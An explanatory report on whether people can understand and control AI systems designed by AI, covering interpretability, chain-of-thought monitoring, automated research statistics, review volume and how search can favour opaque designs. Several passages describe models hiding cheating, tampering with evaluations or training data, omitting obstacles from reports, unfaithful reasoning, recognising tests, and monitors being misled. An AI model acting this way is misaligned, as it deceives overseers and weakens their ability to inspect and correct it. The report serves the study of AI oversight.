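# Can people understand and control AI systems that were designed by AI?

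## What has to be understandable for people to control an AI designed by AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly use their existing systems to design the next ones. A successor system is a new AI system designed wholly or partly by an earlier one. The earlier system may have contributed a few lines of code, or it may have proposed the design, run the experiments and judged the results with little human direction, which is called automated research. The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds its own replacement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares this to a family tree in which a system creates a child, the child creates its own child, and descendants a few generations down may differ greatly from the first system.

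Whether people can control an AI designed by AI depends partly on how much of it they understand. They can understand one part completely and know almost nothing about another.

### A network small enough to read

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a complete language model in 200 lines of Python code. The model learns from a list of 32,000 names and then makes up new ones, such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

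A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network in microgpt has 4,192 weights. To predict which letter follows "emm", the program turns each letter into a list of 16 numbers, multiplies and adds these using the weights, and ends with 27 scores, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a marker that ends the name. A layer is one round of this arithmetic, and its output feeds the next layer. Microgpt has one layer, while large models have a hundred or more. Each layer contains neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one number.

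Microgpt is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading AI systems. Each layer begins with attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. At the second "m" of "emma", for example, attention might bring in information from the "e" because it is a recent vowel. The rest of the layer then processes the result at each position separately.

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts each next letter of a name, and the program computes a loss that measures how wrong the prediction was. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct letter. It is 0 if the network gave that letter a probability of 1, and about 3.3 if it gave all 27 options equal probability. The program calculates whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that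 lowers it. After 1,000 rounds, the loss has fallen to about 2.37, and the weights contain patterns that nobody wrote in, such as how rarely three consonants appear in a row.

Large models usually go through reinforcement learning afterwards. The model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Microgpt leaves this stage out.

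To produce a name, microgpt writes one letter, takes that letter as its next input and writes another. Large models run the same loop, and developers train many of them to write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through this text at some point. Within a single step, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so it can return to an early layer only through a written token (a letter in microgpt, a word or part of a word in a large model).

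### Recipe, weights, reasoning and record

Legibility is how well a competent person can follow what a design does and why it works. Four parts of an AI system and its history can be legible or illegible.

| | In microgpt | In a leading laboratory's model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe: the architecture, data, training method and code | 200 lines of Python and a list of names | The same core algorithm, far more engineering, and trillions of tokens of text |
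| Trained weights | 4,192 numbers | Hundreds of billions of numbers |
| Reasoning at run time | One pass through one layer for each letter | A chain of thought, plus the computation inside the layers |
| Research record | Six versions of the code, from a table of letter counts to the finished program | Experiments, failed attempts and the reasons behind each choice |

Outside inspectors ask for all four of these. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company's list of what they can receive, which includes source code, training data, saved copies of the model, and monitoring systems. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, also gets records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

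The best-known gap is between the recipe and the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn what those lines do. Yet nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, although every weight can be inspected. The recipe hardly gets longer as the network grows. Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models, takes about 600 lines (Willison, 2023).

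Lillicrap and Kording explain the gap by how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no such short list, and any rules a player leaves out still matter. A network that recognises everyday objects has to store many unrelated facts about the world, which no formula can generate. By the same argument, people can't fully understand the recipe either, because it includes the data. A person could be shown every training image and label and still not grasp them as a whole. People really understand only the recipe's architecture, loss and learning rule.

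Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that people who really understood weights could write a good network directly, without training it. AI systems have now tried this. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's Astra, without showing it any images, to write out every weight of a small network for reading handwritten digits. The network did better than chance, but worse than a crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit (82.0% correct) and much worse than a trained network (96.7%).

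Researchers and commentators disagree about how opaque the weights are. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, have one main function. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but objects that the two figures measure different things. Even if the 90% estimate is right, a list of what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining how billions of weights together produce a decision. The laboratories' interpretability teams have become less ambitious about finding such an explanation. Google DeepMind's team turned away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Interpretability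 team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards uses that help safety work within 6 to 18 months.

Developers value a model's chain of thought because it can be readable when the weights are not, but it is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time on average. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava suggests that this test is too strict, since a hint can shape the written steps without being named. Plausible text can also mislead an overseer. In a simulation that Exame describes, an AI monitor missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions,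 and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why the monitor missed more violations when it had the reasoning.

The research record is the easiest of the four to overlook. Microgpt uses two components, RMSNorm and ReLU, where GPT-2, the model it is based on, used others. Anyone can see this in the code, but a reader still had to ask in a comment under it whether Karpathy made the choice to save space or to make training more stable. A large model involves thousands of such choices, and the reasons for them lie in experiments that the final code does not contain.

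An AI designer doesn't necessarily make this worse. Another reader had an AI agent write its own version of microgpt and published the entire dialogue with the code, a fuller record than most human programmers leave. The difficulty is the volume of work to check. Inc. Russia reports that on 30 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister that if AI systems run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss may carry over into later generations.

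### Predicting, inspecting, correcting and stopping

Human controllability is people's ability to predict, inspect, correct and stop a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly states that, in practice, people have to know that a system is doing what they intend and be able to intervene when it is not. The similarly named chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to change what its written reasoning shows when told to, and a high value makes human control harder.

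People can make broad predictions about a model from its recipe and the research record. A competent reader can tell from microgpt's code that it will produce name-like strings, and laboratories run small experiments to choose settings for large training runs. Specific behaviour is much harder to predict. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues' observation that the creators of large models still discover unknown capabilities years after training. People would need to read the weights to predict those capabilities rather than discover them by chance.

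Inspection means finding out what a system is doing and why, either as it happens or after an incident. Inspectors can learn some of this from the system's actions and outputs, and much more from its reasoning when that is readable. When the reasoning stays inside the network's layers, they have to study its internal activity, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's change of direction, because investigations into misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and models now leave more of that unwritten.

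Correction requires the most understanding, at least when the fault lies in a system's aims. Retraining needs only the training recipe, the weights and enough computing power, but it is hard to know what the retraining did. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, note that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model that has learned to hide its cheating can look the same from the outside as one that has stopped. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes today's method as poking and prodding, with no real understanding of why it worked or failed. If engineers could understand the weights, they could find the part of the network responsible, weaken it and check the result. The research record may also show which stage of training introduced the fault.

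Stopping an AI system requires very little understanding of how it works. A person can stop microgpt with one keystroke without knowing what attention is. Stopping a large system requires access to the machines, the authority to use that access, and a design that keeps the system from interfering. People also need a reason to act in time, which depends on inspection. Two obstacles would remain even with a better explanation of the weights. Christiano argues that shutting down a hostile system is harder than it sounds, and Zittrain suggests that people may not want to give up a system's benefits.

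A developer could therefore have a dependable off switch for a successor system and still be unable to tell whether the system's aims need correcting. The switch gives useful but limited control, which becomes more limited as switching the system off causes more disruption.

### The comparison that matters

This opacity did not begin with AI designers, since people designed the transformer and still cannot fully explain what it learns. So if nobody understands the weights of an AI-designed system, we can't conclude anything about its designer from that. The useful comparison is with the system people would otherwise have built, at about the same level of capability.

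Holding capability fixed matters because models are becoming harder to read anyway. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So a successor would probably look more opaque than its predecessor even if the AI's share in the design had no effect.

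An AI designer could make the training recipe, the trained network, or both harder to understand. Machine search automatically generates many candidate designs and keeps those that score best. If it replaced microgpt's rule for updating weights with a forty-term formula that nobody could explain, the recipe would be harder to follow. But the trained network would still be a one-layer transformer that writes one letter at a time, and existing methods for studying such networks would probably work about as well as before.

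An AI system could change a few lines so that the layer's 16 output numbers went back through the layer several times before the program chose a letter. Any programmer could follow that edit. In a large model, though, similar changes could move long reasoning out of text and into lists of numbers (latent reasoning). Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. That would make the model harder to inspect, even though its recipe would be just as clear.

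Changes to an AI's design can also make it easier to understand by accident. Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had contained almost no interpretable neurons. Later improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, without considering interpretability.

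Reading the code is a reasonable way to catch a training recipe that nobody can understand, but it will not reliably catch a clear recipe that produces an opaque model, because the opacity appears only in the trained network. Somebody has to train a network with the recipe, perhaps at small scale, and examine it. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. It assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*.

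## How much of AI development is done by AI, and can people still review it?

Anthropic's check on significant algorithmic advances works only if people can keep up with the research that produces them. AI systems now do a large share of that research, though much more of some parts than others. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) divides the work into six phases, borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, produce more text when writing code than in any other activity, and very little of their text is high-level planning.

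### Writing code

In June 2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, this rose to more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

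In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality. The company thinks Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, as quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

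Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate how producing 8 times as much code affects research output. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, every economic model Kwa considered implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa also discloses that Claude, rather than another human, checked the mathematics.

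None of these figures show who designed anything. A researcher can describe a new training method in two sentences and have an agent write the 500 lines of code that implement it. The agent then accounts for nearly all the lines, even though the researcher came up with the method.

### Running experiments

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures, from OpenAI and from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show that agents do much better at some kinds of work than at others.

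| Type of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, even though agents do badly at some kinds of programming. Both can be true because the share of code includes everything that agents write while people direct and correct them, whereas these rates count only work that agents finished on their own. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people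 a lot of effort to correct.

The success rates are estimates made by AI. For the September report, an AI classifier went through records of agents' sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise since March.

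Agent work has increased faster than success rates. If eight hours of running time count as one agent-workday, each OpenAI researcher used 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. At peak times, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power by then.

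Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, according to Infobae's account of the two companies' figures (2026). No task that Anthropic measured ran without any supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

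### Proposing ideas and choosing directions

People still supply most of the ideas, at least by their own account. OpenAI's November report traces the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November. Pretraining researchers said that people came up with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra and that models only helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

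Credit like this is hard to assign precisely, because a change that makes a failing idea work could count as a detail or as the real discovery. Researchers may overrate their own part, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to promote Codex. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6 Astra as the first model that earlier models played a substantial role in training. That is compatible with the researchers' account if the earlier models were carrying out people's ideas.

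Both models are successor systems, but neither shows what an AI would design by itself. A person took part in each of the conversations with Codex and can probably explain the idea that came out of it. However, human authorship doesn't guarantee a readable model. People came up with all of GPT-6 Astra's core pretraining ideas, yet OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

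AI systems contribute least to choosing what to work on. The tiny share of agents' text devoted to high-level planning is weak evidence for this, because a decision to abandon a line of research fits in one sentence. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In March, Pachocki said that AI could do a week of experimental coding over a weekend but was not yet good enough to design the whole system (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

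Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of judgement, which is choosing the next step in a research session. It took records of real sessions, cut them off just before the researcher made a mistake, and asked Claude what to do next. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a better step than the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The test favours Claude because it includes only sessions where the researcher made a mistake, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would have gone wrong where the researcher was right. According to BeInCrypto, Anthropic warns that Claude has not yet shown research taste, meaning a sense of which problems are most worth working on.

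OpenAI's staff also think agents lack research taste, and some complain of "AI slop" that people have to review closely before using it at larger scale. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

### How much faster development has become

Combining all this into one estimate of AI's contribution is difficult, and staff surveys are a poor basis for one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on such a survey, and criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic believed by August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but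 not yet twice as fast.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 key staff, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index. METR compared how fast this index rose before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had not released. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

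METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The doubling may exaggerate the improvement, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave those answers very little weight, because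 staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR's team also had some internal disagreement, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

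If the estimate is roughly right, reviewers at Anthropic now face about two years' worth of earlier progress in each year.

### More text than people can read

A competent reviewer can follow a 20-line change to the code that filters training data, but not 5,000 such changes a week, even if each one is just as clear. People can therefore become unable to understand the training process as a whole, although they could still understand each part of it.

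In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Simon Lermen of MATS Research estimates how far AI output could exceed what people can read. If a laboratory ran 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens per second, they would produce about a trillion (10^12) tokens a day. A thousand people, each reading 250 words per minute for 40 hours a week, would read 600 million words a week, or a little under 100 million (10^8) a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. A token is on average somewhat shorter than a word, but that hardly affects the result.

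Keeping people informed about all of this work requires shortening it by a factor of about 10,000, and Lermen expects that factor to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or more than 100-fold over four years. If the number of agents grows at the same rate and the number of readers stays the same, the factor reaches about a million by 2030. More efficient algorithms would raise it further.

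The assumed speed of 1,000 tokens per second is high for a leading model. At a tenth of that speed, the agents would still write 1,000 times as much as the readers could read.

By a rough estimate, a person would need 30 working days to read what the median OpenAI researcher's agents wrote in one day in October. That researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens. Assuming that only a tenth of the total paid for new text, because agents also spend money reading code and logs, the agents wrote 4.8 million tokens a day, or about 3.6 million words. A person reading for eight hours at Lermen's speed gets through 120,000 words. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 a day, reading one day's output would take more than a working year. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2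 Astra and Sol*, so the same budget now buys a quarter more text.

The number of human reviewers may fall. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep access to leading coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but a team that made this trade would have fewer people to review its agents' work.

### Reviewing without reading everything

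Nobody has ever read everything a large laboratory produces. Research managers read summaries, look closely at surprising results and trust colleagues with the rest. Much of what agents write, such as abandoned drafts and repeated attempts to fix the same bug, is also of little interest to reviewers. Lermen's ratio therefore overstates how much people need to see, and reviewers have several ways to handle what remains.

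Reviewing a random sample of code changes can catch common faults that a reviewer would recognise, however many changes there are. If 1% of changes contain a certain kind of mistake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are ten thousand changes in total or ten million. Sampling is nearly useless against a rare fault that does great damage. If an agent has tampered with one change in a million, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. A sample may also miss problems that arise only when several harmless-looking changes act together.

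OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes how a model could tamper with AI development by altering evaluation results, generating unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The tampering might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If it got past automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures for later models.

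Summaries cover all the work, but their reliability depends on who writes them. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A person who reads only the report would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A separate AI system could write the summary from the full record instead, so that the agent that did the work couldn't leave things out, but the reader would then depend on the second system's judgement of what matters.

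Developers can add more automatic monitors as the work grows. OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), which is a lot but feasible. Google DeepMind proposes several levels of monitoring, in which monitors that need little computing power pass uncertain cases to more capable ones, and people see only the remaining cases.

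However, the monitors have to be very selective. By Lermen's figures, they would have to pass on fewer than one token in 10,000 for people to be able to read everything they flag. If real problems are much rarer than that, nearly everything flagged will be a false alarm. Lermen points to earlier research on automation, in which people gradually stopped double-checking machines that were usually right. Even when an alarm is correct, people still have to work out what caused the problem and how to fix it.

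A growing volume of text doesn't make review impossible, then, if people can trust the systems that filter it. Lermen doubts they can, because alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) hasn't yet solved the problem of building a trustworthy automated overseer. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, and it would apply even if there were a hundredth as much text.

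### A proof that a computer checked

People can reliably review some mathematical proofs without reading them or trusting their author. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and would take a person almost 12 working years to read at five seconds a line. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

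They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Each step of a Lean proof has to follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. People still have to confirm that the kernel works and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. They also have to read the few lines that state the theorem, along with the definitions they use, to make sure that it really is the Riemann hypothesis.

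A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At the same speed, a person could read it in under three weeks, though understanding it would take longer. The original is more than 200 times as long. Nobody has to trust whoever shortened it, because the kernel can check the short version by itself. A summary of a month's experiments can't be checked this way, so a reviewer has to go back to the full record to find out whether it left out something important.

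Parts of AI development allow checks of this kind. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing program and gives the same output. Both requirements are exact, so an engineer could accept the new program without understanding it. In principle, a proof could show that the outputs match for every possible input. An engineer can also rerun an experiment to check a claim that a change reduces a model's loss by 2%.

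"Safe to deploy" has no exact statement of this kind. Lermen notes that researchers still disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned, and that they struggle to define qualities such as honesty or willingness to accept correction, let alone score them. Safety also depends on what users, attackers and other AI systems will do with a model after its release, and nobody can write that down as a set of axioms. A developer could choose a narrower property with an exact definition, such as a model never producing any sentence from a fixed list. A computer might be able to prove that a model has this property, but the model could still do harm in many other ways.

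Developers test their models instead, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Developers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested than in GPT-6 Astra. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29%.

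## Why might automated research favour designs that people cannot follow?

Reviewers would struggle with the volume of AI-written work even if all of it were easy to understand. There are also several arguments that the designs themselves will become harder to follow as AI systems do more of the designing. Most of these arguments depend on how search works, how research teams communicate and how quickly designs change, rather than on the AI wanting to hide anything.

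### Search that rewards only a score

If machine search scores designs only on performance, a tangled design survives as easily as a tidy one that works equally well. And if far more of the well-performing designs are tangled than tidy, a search that can try anything will probably end with a tangled one.

The essay *Codesign for Legibility (to AI and Everyone Else)* notes that evolutionary processes often don't penalise designs for being hard to understand. It adds that rewarding legibility might not be enough. Each small step of evolution has to improve the score, so evolution can miss a much clearer design if every path to it passes through lower-scoring ones.

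In one example, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a search program design a circuit on a real chip (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and software could change what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, where 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock to time the waves, which would have made the task easy. The cells reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves, and many people thought the task was impossible.

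The program began with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each onto the chip and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering earlier strings, favouring those with high scores. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output had no visible faults.

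Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed by holding the output of one cell after another constant, and undoing the change whenever performance fell. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but it also got worse when Thompson fixed the output of certain cells that had no connected path to the circuit's output. One of them computed a result that went nowhere, yet fixing it severely reduced performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram. Later analysis explained much of the circuit, including the unconnected cells, which lay beside signal paths where timing was critical. The physical effect that let the circuit measure the length of a wave remained unknown.

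An engineer designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately, limiting how the parts interact, and repeating the process at larger scales. The search could skip these steps because it tested whole circuits. The resulting circuit was compact but depended on conditions that nobody had specified. Heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit could tell apart. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, but another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

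Thompson's candidates began as random bits, whereas in automated AI research, language models write their designs as code. They learned to code from human programs, which mostly consist of named parts with separate jobs. Engineers also built the computers that run the code to keep those parts separate, so one function can't normally influence another through the power supply.

Training can still create hidden dependencies. In the discussion under *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, a 2021 forum essay, one participant describes spending days looking for the cause of a model's disappointing accuracy. The cause was a bug in a matrix multiplication routine. The bug was hard to notice because the model had learned to work around it during training and still functioned.

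Even if the code starts out tidy, it can gradually lose its structure if agents make thousands of edits and keep whichever ones raise the score. This argument mainly concerns the recipe, because ordinary training already finds the weights through a search that rewards only a score. That helps explain why people can't read the weights, whoever wrote the recipe.

### Growing an AI instead of building it

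Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, imagined taking machine search much further. In what Clune calls the manual approach, people invent components such as attention and then work out how to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn nearly everything. It would search for architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which its candidates learn. Clune cites biological evolution as evidence that this can work, because a simple process produced human intelligence, though with an enormous amount of computation.

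Clune thought such an algorithm would probably produce a machine "whose inner workings we do not understand". People understand things by building them, and nobody would have built this machine piece by piece. Developers would also have less control over the machine's values. For instance, if the algorithm made candidates compete to survive, as animals do, it might favour deception or violence.

Clune also gave a reason to doubt that this extra opacity matters. Neural networks were already inscrutable in 2019, and later ones might be so hard to understand that it would make no difference how they were produced. However, people might work out how a very complex network operates if they had many years to study it, and Clune argued that for safety they need to understand it around the time very powerful AI first appears. Clune still recommended more research on AI-generating algorithms, partly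 in the belief that somebody would pursue them anyway and that society should know the risks.

Today's automated research looks more like the manual approach, with AI agents doing the work that people used to do. An agent proposes a component, adds it to a recipe and tests it. If building something brings understanding, the agents may now gain much of that understanding instead of people.

### Work that no colleague has to understand

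Human researchers have to explain their designs to each other in order to persuade a manager to pay for an experiment, divide the work among a team and hand it over when they leave. A design that nobody can explain will have trouble at each of these steps. AI agents can work together without giving explanations that people could follow, so one of the pressures that kept designs understandable weakens as agents take over the research.

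There are small signs of this already. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours, where they helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. An engineer who has to answer the same question every week has a good reason to simplify the system or document it better, but loses that reason when an agent answers the question instead.

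Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, expects that research managers will eventually read AI-written reports on projects that even the world's leading experts don't understand, and that the reports will arrive faster with each new model. People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue, and Anthropic says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without human help. If an agent's idea makes no sense to the people who decide what to pursue, they may not give it the computing power to test the idea at scale.

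Agents also have practical reasons to keep designs modular. If a thousand of them work on the same code, each must be able to change one part without breaking the rest. When a training run fails, somebody has to find the cause, which Clune considers extremely difficult in a system of dozens or hundreds of interacting parts. An agent that takes over a task with no memory of earlier work depends on the code and notes, much as a new employee does.

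These needs will probably preserve some structure, but the parts could still be too complicated for people. An agent that can take in 100,000 lines of code at once might work with modules that no person could keep in mind. *Codesign for Legibility* points out that programming languages have always aimed to help people understand programs, and that AI agents will have alternatives to natural language when they coordinate.

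Human teams have not always put clarity first, however. According to the same essay, language designers sometimes include complications because programmers enjoy solving puzzles, and people may prefer harder designs that let them show off their skill. An AI agent with no reputation to build might write plainer code than some human engineers.

### Gains that accumulate faster than explanations

It usually takes longer to explain why a change works than to find out that it does. Interactions between changes widen this gap. Suppose two changes each reduce a model's loss by 1% on their own but reduce it by 4% together. About half of the improvement comes from the interaction, and studying each change alone would not explain that half. The number of pairs that could interact also grows quickly, from 190 with 20 changes to 19,900 with 200. If AI systems find useful changes quickly and developers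 adopt them as soon as tests show that they help, the design will accumulate interactions that nobody has explained.

Researchers had this problem long before AI agents began doing research. Clune describes projects that combined roughly six to thirteen components, in which researchers could not establish what each component contributed, let alone test the combinations. Thirteen components that can each be included or left out give 8,192 possible versions.

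Another participant in the 2021 forum discussion reports improving on three peer-reviewed papers within a few months, each time because the original researchers had not fully understood why their own technique worked. This is only an anecdote, but publishing techniques without fully understanding them is a familiar practice, and automated research could speed it up. Piper quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. The difficulty may come as much from the systems' capability as from the number of changes made to them.

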